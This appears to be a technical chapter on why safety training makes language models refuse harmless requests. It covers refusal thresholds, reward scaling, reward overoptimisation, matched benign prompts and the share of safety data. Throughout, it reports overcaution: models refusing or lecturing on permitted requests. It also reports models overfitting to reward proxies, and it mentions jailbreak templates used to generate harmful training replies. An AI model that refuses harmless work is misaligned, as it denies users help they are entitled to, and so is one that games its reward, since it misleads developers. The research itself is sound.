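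Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) estimated these quantities for 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They kept the users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. The average $c$ was 0.302 when the prompt stressed refusal and 0.553 when it stressed answering. At a separation of 2.4, close to the study's average, that difference would raise correct refusals from 74% to 82% and wrong refusals from 4% to 7%.

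More detailed instructions did not help the models tell requests apart either. When the prompt went from a vague priority to explicit conditions with a default for uncertain cases, $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363, but $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. $d'$ depended mostly on the model. These figures are averages over uneven samples, because the ten open models were each tested on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. A small language model labelled the replies, and a human checker agreed with only 69% of the final labels in a sample from those three models.

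The refusal threshold can move for reasons unrelated to the request. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same two measures to models that accept images and finds that including a blank image moves the threshold.

A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so these experiments can't explain why retraining would move the threshold. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied that directly in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* by fine-tuning three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. In the two larger models, more than 90% of replies to harmful prompts became safe, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. Both kinds of refusal rose together during training. One harmful prompt asked about "terminating people I don't like", and its harmless counterpart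 asked about eliminating jobs at a company. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

Lu and colleagues explain this by how training on one prompt changes the reply to another. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta P(y\mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

Here the model has trained on reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\Delta P(y\mid x')$ is the resulting change in the probability that it gives the same reply to a different prompt $x'$. $K$ measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also teaches it to refuse $x'$. The team found that $K$ between toxic prompts and harmless look-alikes was high at the start and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Nothing in the data trained the model to treat them differently, and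 shared trigger words such as "kill" make the model more likely to confuse them.

### Rewards on unequal scales

Reinforcement learning can also shift a model towards refusal when the scale of the safety scores changes. Suppose a developer rewards each reply with 0.7 times its helpfulness score plus 0.3 times its safety score, and the policy has written both an answer and a refusal for one borderline request. If the developer then replaces the safety reward model with one that ranks replies in the same order but gives scores five times as large, the refusal's total can overtake the answer's.

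| Reply | Helpfulness score | Old safety score | Total with old safety model | Total with new safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

The refusal now has the higher combined reward, although the weights are still 0.7 and 0.3 and each reward model still ranks the two replies in the same order. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that is equally likely to write either reply, the formula for the best policy gives a 54% chance of a refusal, up from 16%.

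A new reward model can easily have a different scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labellers preferred one reply. The fitted gap is 0.4 points if 60% of them prefer it and 4.6 if 99% do. Labellers may agree almost unanimously that a reply shouldn't insult the user but split over which of two explanations is clearer. The gap is then much larger for the insult than for clarity, whether or not the developer considers avoiding insults that much more important.

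A reward signal's influence on training is therefore its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves a version of this for GRPO, a method that compares several replies to the same prompt. When developers add reward signals with equal weights, the training signal correlates more strongly with whichever has the higher variance. The paper gives an example of two rewards with variances of 1 and 5. If they are independent, their sum has a correlation of 0.41 with the first and 0.91 with the second, so training mostly follows the second.

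GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which does not restore the balance between the individual rewards. In a worked example with three rewards, *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the variance of one reward (14.17) is about 91% of the variance of their sum (15.55). That reward therefore largely determines the divisor for all three. The division keeps their relative weights but shrinks the signal from the two smaller rewards along with the large one.

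Adding rewards before normalising them can also stop training from giving extra weight to the replies that a developer most wants. *GDPO* (2026) considers two yes-or-no rewards and groups of two replies. Suppose one reward is for safety and the other for helpfulness. In one group, the better reply earns both rewards, while in another it earns only the safety reward. The other reply in each group earns neither. GRPO gives the better reply the same relative score in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a two-point lead and a one-point lead. Training then reinforces a safe and helpful reply no more than one that is only safe. A common remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them.

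### Overoptimisation

Training too long on even a single, sensibly scaled reward can make a model worse. Early in training, replies that score higher are usually better. Later, the policy increasingly produces replies that the reward model scores too highly, and real quality can fall while the score continues to rise. This is called overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

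Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration at OpenAI. Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies and checked the gold score along the way. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

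$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In this formula $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best stopping point is therefore very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106. Larger proxies had lower values of $\beta$, so developers could train against them for longer. Larger policies gained less from training but overoptimised about as much. Small proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

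Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score. A reply that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average on the true score. Selecting on the proxy therefore delivers half the apparent gain, but the true score still rises. For the true score to fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, the proxy's errors must be more systematic. For instance, a reward model trained on mild caution might give its highest scores to replies with three disclaimers, even though its training data contained no such replies. The developer would then see the safety score rise while users got worse answers.

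The setting was artificial because the gold model is not a person, but researchers have since found the same pattern with other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, and reports that it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. DPO and related methods also overoptimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described how often GPT-4 preferred replies from models trained with these methods to the human-written replies in the dataset. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not prevent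 overoptimisation.

Products go through many rounds of updates. In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimisation diminished as researchers retrained the reward model on fresh data in each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

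How far should a policy move, given the amount of preference data behind the reward model? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the real improvement:

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible replies, and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles the one for the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. A KL divergence of $K$ allows a policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ replies, but $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and only some of these are relevant. The tighter limit determines the gain.

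Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. With $p=1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. An update may contain only a few thousand new pairs about the behaviour it is meant to change. If the same law holds for one narrow behaviour, those pairs can support only a modest change, and a developer who keeps training until the problem has vanished may go well beyond what the data supports.

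Evidence from real systems seldom shows clearly whether overoptimisation caused a regression after RLHF. For sycophancy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that earlier work was mostly observational and often could not show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two had made the models more agreeable.

### Interference inside the reward model

The conflict can arise inside a reward model that judges both helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as from how developers use reward signals. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the source of this conflict in small models' neurons, the individual units whose activations carry information through a network.

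They trained 54 reward models on comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, training each on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, with three runs per combination. They tested each model on held-out comparisons of the kind it had trained on. Models trained on both kinds were less accurate than the average of the two models trained on one kind each. In SmolLM2, this deficit shrank with size, from about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 showed no such trend, with deficits of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points for the small, medium and large versions, although the results for the large one varied widely between runs. Anthropic found in 2022 that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected much larger models less, which fits the SmolLM2 result better.

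Next, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data and switched them off. Without its most active neurons, the harmlessness specialist lost 12 points on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. The helpfulness specialist lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks. The neurons that supported one goal seemed to reduce performance on the other.

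The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. In the mixed model, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered them by at most slightly more than a point.

This shows that the shared neurons matter. To test whether they also conflict, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each task +1 if the two specialists' activations changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, which is good evidence of conflict. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to show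 much.

The specialists' results on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts for contrast, suggest that the experiment does not show an unavoidable conflict. The table gives the share of cases in which each reward model correctly preferred a refusal or an answer, averaged over all the models. The last column applies the threshold model to those shares.

| Trained on | Correctly preferred refusal | Correctly preferred answer | Separation $d'$ |
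|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 0.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 0.2 |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 1.4 |

The harmlessness specialist looks excellent on prompts that deserve a refusal because it favours refusals on almost all prompts. The helpfulness specialist favours answering on almost all prompts. The mixed model does worse than each specialist on the prompts that suit that specialist, but it is the only one of the three with much ability to distinguish prompts that deserve a refusal from those that deserve an answer. Part of what Tanwar and Atanasova count as a loss from mixing occurs because the mixed model no longer favours the same kind of response almost regardless of the prompt.

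The "behavioural retention" measure has a similar problem. It is the share of items the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one specialist got right. The averages were 0.57 for helpfulness tasks and 0.62 for harmlessness tasks. These figures don't necessarily show a serious loss, because if one specialist nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, one of them will get almost every item right. On items with two options, a mixed model that guessed at random would still retain about half.

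The opposing effects in the shared neurons may have the same cause. Each specialist saw only half the data, so one learned to favour refusals and the other to favour answers, and their neurons would have opposing effects even if a better-trained model could satisfy both goals. The mixed models' worse results on held-out comparisons and on several tests unrelated to refusing are still evidence of real interference. However, the experiments covered only small reward models and did not use them to train policies.

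### How much of the conflict is poor discrimination

If safety and helpfulness were bound to conflict, models that refuse few harmless requests should tend to answer many harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such tendency across 21 open models. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four of the models show how much they differed on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal that also contains harmful prompts:

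| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen made few errors of either kind, while Airavata, a model for Hindi, made many of both. Putting these rates into the threshold model gives separations of roughly 5.4 for Qwen, 4.0 for Llama, 3.3 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for Airavata. The figures are approximate because Al Hasan and Biswas counted a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, even if the model didn't refuse. The two language models that judged the replies also disagreed considerably about harmful compliance, though not about over-refusal.

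Making one model stricter may still make it less helpful, despite the missing correlation across models. Differences in threshold make the correlation more negative, because models that refuse more comply less, while differences in separation make it more positive, because better models make fewer errors of both kinds. These effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation near zero even if every model has a trade-off. Qwen's result is more informative than the correlation because it shows that, at least on this test, a 7-billion-parameter model can have both error rates below 1%.

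A better argument that the conflict is avoidable is that researchers have deliberately improved discrimination. Lu and colleagues added a short stage before their ordinary safety training, which they left unchanged. They took 250 harmless prompts that looked toxic and 500 toxic ones, and trained the model to represent the two groups differently in a middle layer. They aimed to reduce $K$, so that refusals learned on one group would spread less to the other.

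For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell from 95% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, both improved, from 72% to 83% on harmless prompts and from 72% to 81% on harmful ones. Changing the refusal threshold alone could not have improved both. However, a judge comparing the 7-billion-parameter model's general replies with those from ordinary safety training preferred the new ones only 45.8% of the time, and scores on some knowledge tests dropped by a few points. The 71% may also be too high, because the test for refusals looked for typical phrases and would miss an evasive answer.

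A model can discriminate poorly between harmful and harmless requests even when it internally represents which ones are harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied the opposite regression, in which training on harmless data makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary instructions, code, mathematics or medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. When asked for help robbing a bank, one Llama model trained on general instructions began a numbered plan, while the same model trained on school mathematics still refused.

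The team had first fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the reply began, however, harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. At this point, versions that had become less safe kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in versions that had not.

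These models still had the information, but it apparently had less effect on their behaviour. The probe can't prove this, because it detects whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. The test was also easy, since the harmless requests were ordinary instructions rather than requests that only sound harmful, such as the question about killing a process. Still, a developer who saw only the rise in harmful compliance might spend the next update training the model to recognise harmful requests, which it could already do.

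Most of the conflict in these studies looks like a shortcoming of particular models and training methods, and developers can reduce it. Some will remain because people with different purposes can send the same words. A worried parent and someone planning a poisoning may both ask which common medicines are dangerous together. If nothing else in the conversation distinguishes them, no training can teach a model to tell them apart, and answering both or refusing both will be wrong for one of them.

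A model also has options other than those two. It can tell the parent which combinations to avoid without explaining how to make an overdose hard to detect, or it can ask what the user needs. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments, prompts that encouraged clarification raised the share of replies that asked for it from 32% to 47%, and prompts that encouraged limited, safe help raised the share that gave it from 2.8% to 6.8%. But clarifying questions delay the answer for someone with an urgent and innocent question.

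## Choosing and balancing the new preference data

A model needs training data with both harmful requests and innocent ones that resemble them to learn to tell the two apart. Safety data often contains only harmful requests, paired with refusals, because such requests usually prompt the update.

### Deciding what must change

The developer first writes down which replies must change and which similar replies must stay as they are. Suppose the deployed model has explained how to secretly track a partner's phone. The update should stop that, but the model should still explain how to find one's own lost phone, or how to check a phone for hidden tracking software. The replies that must stay the same determine which harmless prompts to collect.

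The best prompts are ones the model has handled badly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company collected such prompts for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. In each round, staff trained a model, generated prompts that made it help with something harmful or refuse something harmless, and added those prompts to the next round's data.

Before reinforcement learning, the company also removed tasks that the model already handled reliably, so that training would concentrate on the remaining mistakes. In an update, training on other data could later make the model refuse one of the removed prompts, and the remaining training data would not correct this. The developer should therefore at least keep those prompts for testing.

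Borderline prompts deserve the most attention. Reflection sorts its test prompts into four levels, and the released model made most of its mistakes in the middle two:

| Type of request | Correct reply | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an innocent-looking purpose | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

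### Why safety pairs can teach refusal itself

Suppose a reward model looks at only one feature of a reply, which is whether it is a refusal. It adds $a$ points to the score of any refusal, and $b$ more points if the request is harmful:

$$r(x,y) = a\,R(y) + b\,R(y)\,H(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is 1 if reply $y$ is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $H(x)$ is 1 if request $x$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. If every safety pair consists of a harmful request, a chosen refusal and a rejected answer, the refusal always scores $a+b$ higher than the answer, so the Bradley–Terry loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(a+b)$.

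Raising $a$ or $b$ by the same amount reduces this loss equally. If both start at zero, training raises them together, and each is 2 when the lead reaches 4 points. The reward model then scores refusals 2 points higher on harmless requests too. It would predict that a labeller prefers refusing a harmless request 88% of the time, although its training data contained no such requests.

When an answer to a harmless request is preferred over a refusal, the pair's loss is $-\log\sigma(-a)$, and minimising it pushes $a$ down. For the right reply to lead by 4 points on both harmless and harmful requests, $a$ must be −4 and $b$ must be 8. Every refusal then loses 4 points, and a refusal of a harmful request also gains 8.

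Ordinary helpfulness data is not enough to solve the problem, because few of its harmless requests contain words like "kill", "poison" or "break into". The reward model can therefore fit both datasets by favouring refusals whenever such a word appears. To remove that shortcut, the developer needs harmless requests that contain the same words.

### Collecting harmful prompts with benign look-alikes

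The table shows a harmful prompt and its benign twin as two preference pairs.

| | Harmful prompt | Benign twin |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | How do I get into a locked filing cabinet at work and take confidential files without anyone noticing? | How do I get into a locked filing cabinet at work? It's mine, and I've lost the key. |
| **Chosen reply** | Taking those files could cost you your job and expose other people's private information. If you need them for a complaint, a lawyer can request them formally. | Look for a number stamped on the lock. The manufacturer or a locksmith can usually cut a new key from it. |
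| **Rejected reply** | Explains how to force the lock and hide the damage. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with opening locks. |

The words "locked filing cabinet" appear in both prompts, so they no longer predict whether helping or declining is preferred. To get both pairs right, the reward model has to use the rest of the prompt.

The prompts are adapted from an example in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, where Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of matching. Their term "refusal triggers" means the harmless parts of a harmful training prompt that a model comes to associate with refusing. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, the triggers might include making a video and even the phrase "Can you help me". To find these triggers, the researchers told GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from each training prompt and keep everything else. They kept a rewritten prompt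 only if GPT-4o answered it.

A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts at first, and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful prompts and refusals alone. Adding benign examples and giving them 80% of the weight in training lowered the refusal rate only to 71%. When the researchers reworded the prompts to keep just the general idea, the same model refused 45% of them.

They then compared two sets of benign training examples, each combined with the same harmful data. One set had 248 examples built from the refusal triggers, and the other had about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They started from "uncensored" models, which answer most harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

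| Test | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| General dialogue (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
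| **Attack success on harmful requests** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples led to far fewer wrong refusals than the general examples, although there were only about a ninetieth as many of them. The model still refused more than half of the harmless requests on two of the five tests, and on all five it refused more than it had before training. The paper's statement that the method brings refusals below the starting level is therefore wrong for this model. Attack success was also a few points higher than with the general examples on all three attack tests.

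Other results were also mixed. For a Qwen model, matched examples cut refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench only from 90% to 75%, and the rate before training was 6%. When the researchers trained Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, it refused 18% of the same harmless requests with matched examples and 67% with general ones. However, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was higher with matched examples, at 25.3% compared with 8.2% with general ones.

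The matched examples made Llama 3 readier to answer, but also better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On JailbreakBench, its separation between the two, the $d'$ of the threshold model, was about 0.8 after supervised fine-tuning with general examples and 1.7 with matched ones. (The calculation treats the 0% attack success rate as 0.5%, since a rate of exactly zero would make $d'$ infinite.)

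The absolute rates are less informative than the comparison, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics questions would be unusable as a product. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". When a reply contains no such phrase, this method counts it as a successful attack even if it safely redirects a harmful request, and as help even if it evades a harmless one.

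The benign examples had to resemble the harmful ones closely. When the researchers trained on looser paraphrases of the triggers, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. A developer who asks contractors for "some harmless prompts about security" may get much less benefit than one who edits each harmful prompt into a harmless one.

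### Labelling helpfulness and safety separately

A labeller who must choose the better of two replies to a dangerous request has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and other labellers may weigh them differently. If labellers instead judge separately which reply is more helpful and which is safer, the developer can set the balance later and change it without paying for new labels.

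Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) published *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a large dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In one example, the prompt asks how to obtain the most effective poisons. The reply that starts to explain gets the helpfulness label, and the reply that declines gets the safety label. A single combined label goes to the reply that declines.

The dataset contains 166,800 preference comparisons, some with separate labels for helpfulness and safety and some with a single combined label. It also labels 265,000 individual replies as safe or unsafe, which comparisons can't show because the safer of two replies may still be dangerous. Unsafe replies are also labelled by type of harm (19 categories) and severity (three levels). Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm affects whole groups for a long time. A developer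 can use these levels to penalise severe mistakes more heavily.

The team trained three small models with each kind of preference label and compared them with the original models. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the trained model's replies.

| Model | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
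| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained with separate labels were more helpful and more harmless, though for Alpaca 1 the gain in harmlessness was tiny. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because Ji and colleagues also trained those models with a different algorithm, which uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Separate labels make such an algorithm possible, but the experiment can't show how much they would help without it. Most of the prompts came from language models that the team had asked for examples of each category of harm, so a developer using the dataset would still need to add benign twins.

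Reflection asks labellers for even more detail. They score each reply from 1 to 5 on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and compare it with a reference reply. For safety, they judge whether the reply handles sensitive content responsibly "without over-refusing". A reply with a good tone doesn't preach or flatter. Five people label each pair, and the company averages the labels from the three who agree most. This reduces the effect of careless labelling, but it may discard a thoughtful minority view about when caution is needed.

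The company collects new labels every two weeks on replies from its latest models, using 200 to 300 prompts. At first, labellers' overall preference depended most on whether a reply covered everything the user had asked. As the models improved, it depended more on whether the reply stayed on point. Pairs from an earlier update can therefore train a model to correct a fault it no longer has, such as leaving things out, and make its answers longer without improving them.

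In these ratings, a single factor for general quality correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, so one label may capture most of what matters for everyday questions. Separate labels are probably most useful for sensitive prompts, where the more helpful reply is often not the safer one.

### Setting the share of safety data

Beyond some point, adding more safety data does more harm than good. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two small chat models on about 260,000 general examples mixed with different amounts of safety data. GPT-4 judged whether the models' replies were safe on 3,000 public conversations and 10,000 difficult queries from the team's search app. The last column shows the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

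| Model and safety data | Safe replies, public conversations | Safe replies, difficult queries | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 80.6% | 53.8% | 67.3 |
| 20,000 examples | 90.3% | 70.9% | 67.3 |
| 60,000 examples | 95.2% | 77.6% | 59.8 |
| 14,000 selected examples, new method | 93.5% | 90.2% | 67.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 65.8% | 54.5% | 79.5 |
| 20,000 examples | 84.7% | 69.9% | 79.3 |
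| 60,000 examples | 90.5% | 76.6% | 71.0 |
| 14,000 selected examples, new method | 92.0% | 90.8% | 80.4 |

The first 20,000 safety examples made both models much safer and barely reduced their ability. Going from 20,000 to 60,000 raised the share of safety data from 7% to 19% of the mix. The share of safe replies rose by another 5 to 7 points, but ability fell by about 8 points. Llama's score for school mathematics, for example, fell from 82% to 73%.

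Tan and colleagues say that too much safety data makes a model "overly safe", so that it refuses without understanding the risk. The table shows a loss of general ability, but its figures don't test this claim directly, because a refusal counts as a safe reply and the ability tests contain no harmless requests written to sound dangerous.

The models trained on the 14,000 selected examples also used a new training method, so better data alone does not explain their results. The new method trains only on the parts of a reply that clearly earned a high or low score. In a further experiment that separates the two changes, the team trained Qwen on the selected examples with ordinary DPO. This model gave safe replies to 75% of the difficult queries and had an average ability score of 80.3. It was nearly as safe as the model trained on 60,000 unselected examples, with less than a quarter of the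 data and no loss of ability. Most of the further rise to about 90% safe replies came from the new method.

To select the examples, the researchers divided harmful prompts into those with a harmful intention but no alarming words, such as a sarcastic insult, and those that mention something prohibited, perhaps with no bad intention. The models learned to handle the first kind from about 3,000 examples, and more made little difference. On the second kind, safety continued to improve as the team added up to 100,000 examples, which the team attributes to missing knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't know that acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller and acetomorphine is heroin can't tell which question is dangerous. Letting the model look terms up and check its own reply raised safety on the second kind from 73% to 90%, so preference data may be the wrong way to fix this problem.

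The selected set had 10,000 prompts with prohibited content, 3,000 with harmful intentions and 1,000 with both. The researchers recommend roughly 3 to 5 examples with prohibited content, 1 or 2 with harmful intentions and up to 1 with both for every 100 general examples. A developer could start from these figures, but they come from two small models and one company's rules. Those rules forbid the models to discuss some politically sensitive events, so another developer might count some of the "safe" replies as over-refusals.

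Reflection also keeps the share of safety data small. For Beam, it first trained an "alignment teacher", a separate model whose behaviour Beam would later learn from. Safety made up 1.6% of the examples in the teacher's supervised fine-tuning and a fixed 5% of the mix in reinforcement learning. That 5% contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Fixing the share prevents a large new batch of safety tasks from taking up more of the training run.

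### Checking what the rejected replies teach

A model learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, so the rejected ones need as much care as the chosen ones. In the safety data Nvidia built for the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model, the chosen reply to a harmful prompt is safe and the rejected one is harmful. For safe prompts, the chosen reply is an ordinary answer and the rejected one is an over-refusal.

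Nvidia had to produce the bad replies deliberately. It got harmful replies by using jailbreak templates, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, or by asking directly and keeping the replies that a safety classifier flagged. It got over-refusals by using templates that make a model refuse. Five open models replied to each prompt, and after filtering, Nvidia randomly selected one good reply as the chosen one and one bad reply as the rejected one. Because both the chosen and the rejected replies come from several models, the reward model can't do well just by relying on one model's style.

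Over-refusals made from templates are probably more obvious than real ones. A reward model trained on them may learn to penalise "I can't help with that" but not replies like the one in which GPT-5.2 Instant lectured an archer about weapons before giving the formulas. A developer can add real examples from the deployed model, including answers that are vague, preachy or full of warnings, and pair each with a direct answer.

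The wording of chosen refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical safety response into a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The study found that training on the stock phrases made models rely on superficial cues, so a model might refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it resembles "How do I shoot someone?". Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and rarely reduced safety.

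A plausible reason is that the same apology fits every harmful request, so a model can produce it after noticing a single word. To write a rationale, it has to identify what makes the particular request harmful. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* trained models to imitate responses and included no models above 80 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to preference pairs in a large model. The approach is easy to try, though, and the chosen reply to the harmful filing-cabinet prompt above already begins with a reason instead of an apology.

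Before training, a developer can check the data by fitting a small classifier to predict the preferred reply from the replies alone, without the prompts. If the classifier succeeds mainly by detecting refusals, the reward model can learn the same shortcut. In a set with equal numbers of harmful prompts and closely matched benign ones, detecting refusals should do little to predict which reply was preferred.

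Reflection has a way to predict which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of the sampled replies, and its reward is $g$ standard deviations higher than that of the alternatives in the same group, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, $t$ counts training steps and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training set-up. The behaviour spreads if $g$ is positive and dies out if it is negative. It changes fastest when it appears in half of the replies, and nearly three times as fast then as when it appears in a tenth.

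The company measured $\pi$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of scored replies before training, and estimated the constant from one earlier run. The equation correctly predicted whether unwanted habits would grow or shrink under different rewards. The published examples cover habits such as needless formatting, but a developer could measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in the same way. If those refusals receive higher rewards than answers at the start, the data or the reward needs fixing before training begins.

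Even accurate examples can change a model's behaviour outside their own subject. Some of the alignment teacher's tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and it then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. In response, the company lowered the reward for needless follow-up questions, asking for clarification instead of answering, and unwarranted refusals. It based the size of each penalty on the automatic grader's accuracy against human labels.

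### What happened to refusals in Beam

Reinforcement learning made the alignment teacher more cautious, even though the training mix included harmless tasks. Compared with the model after supervised fine-tuning, it refused or redirected 8.3% more harmful requests but answered 10.5% fewer harmless ones, both in relative terms. This is expected from a mix with five harmful tasks for every harmless one, but confirming the cause would require a run with a different ratio.

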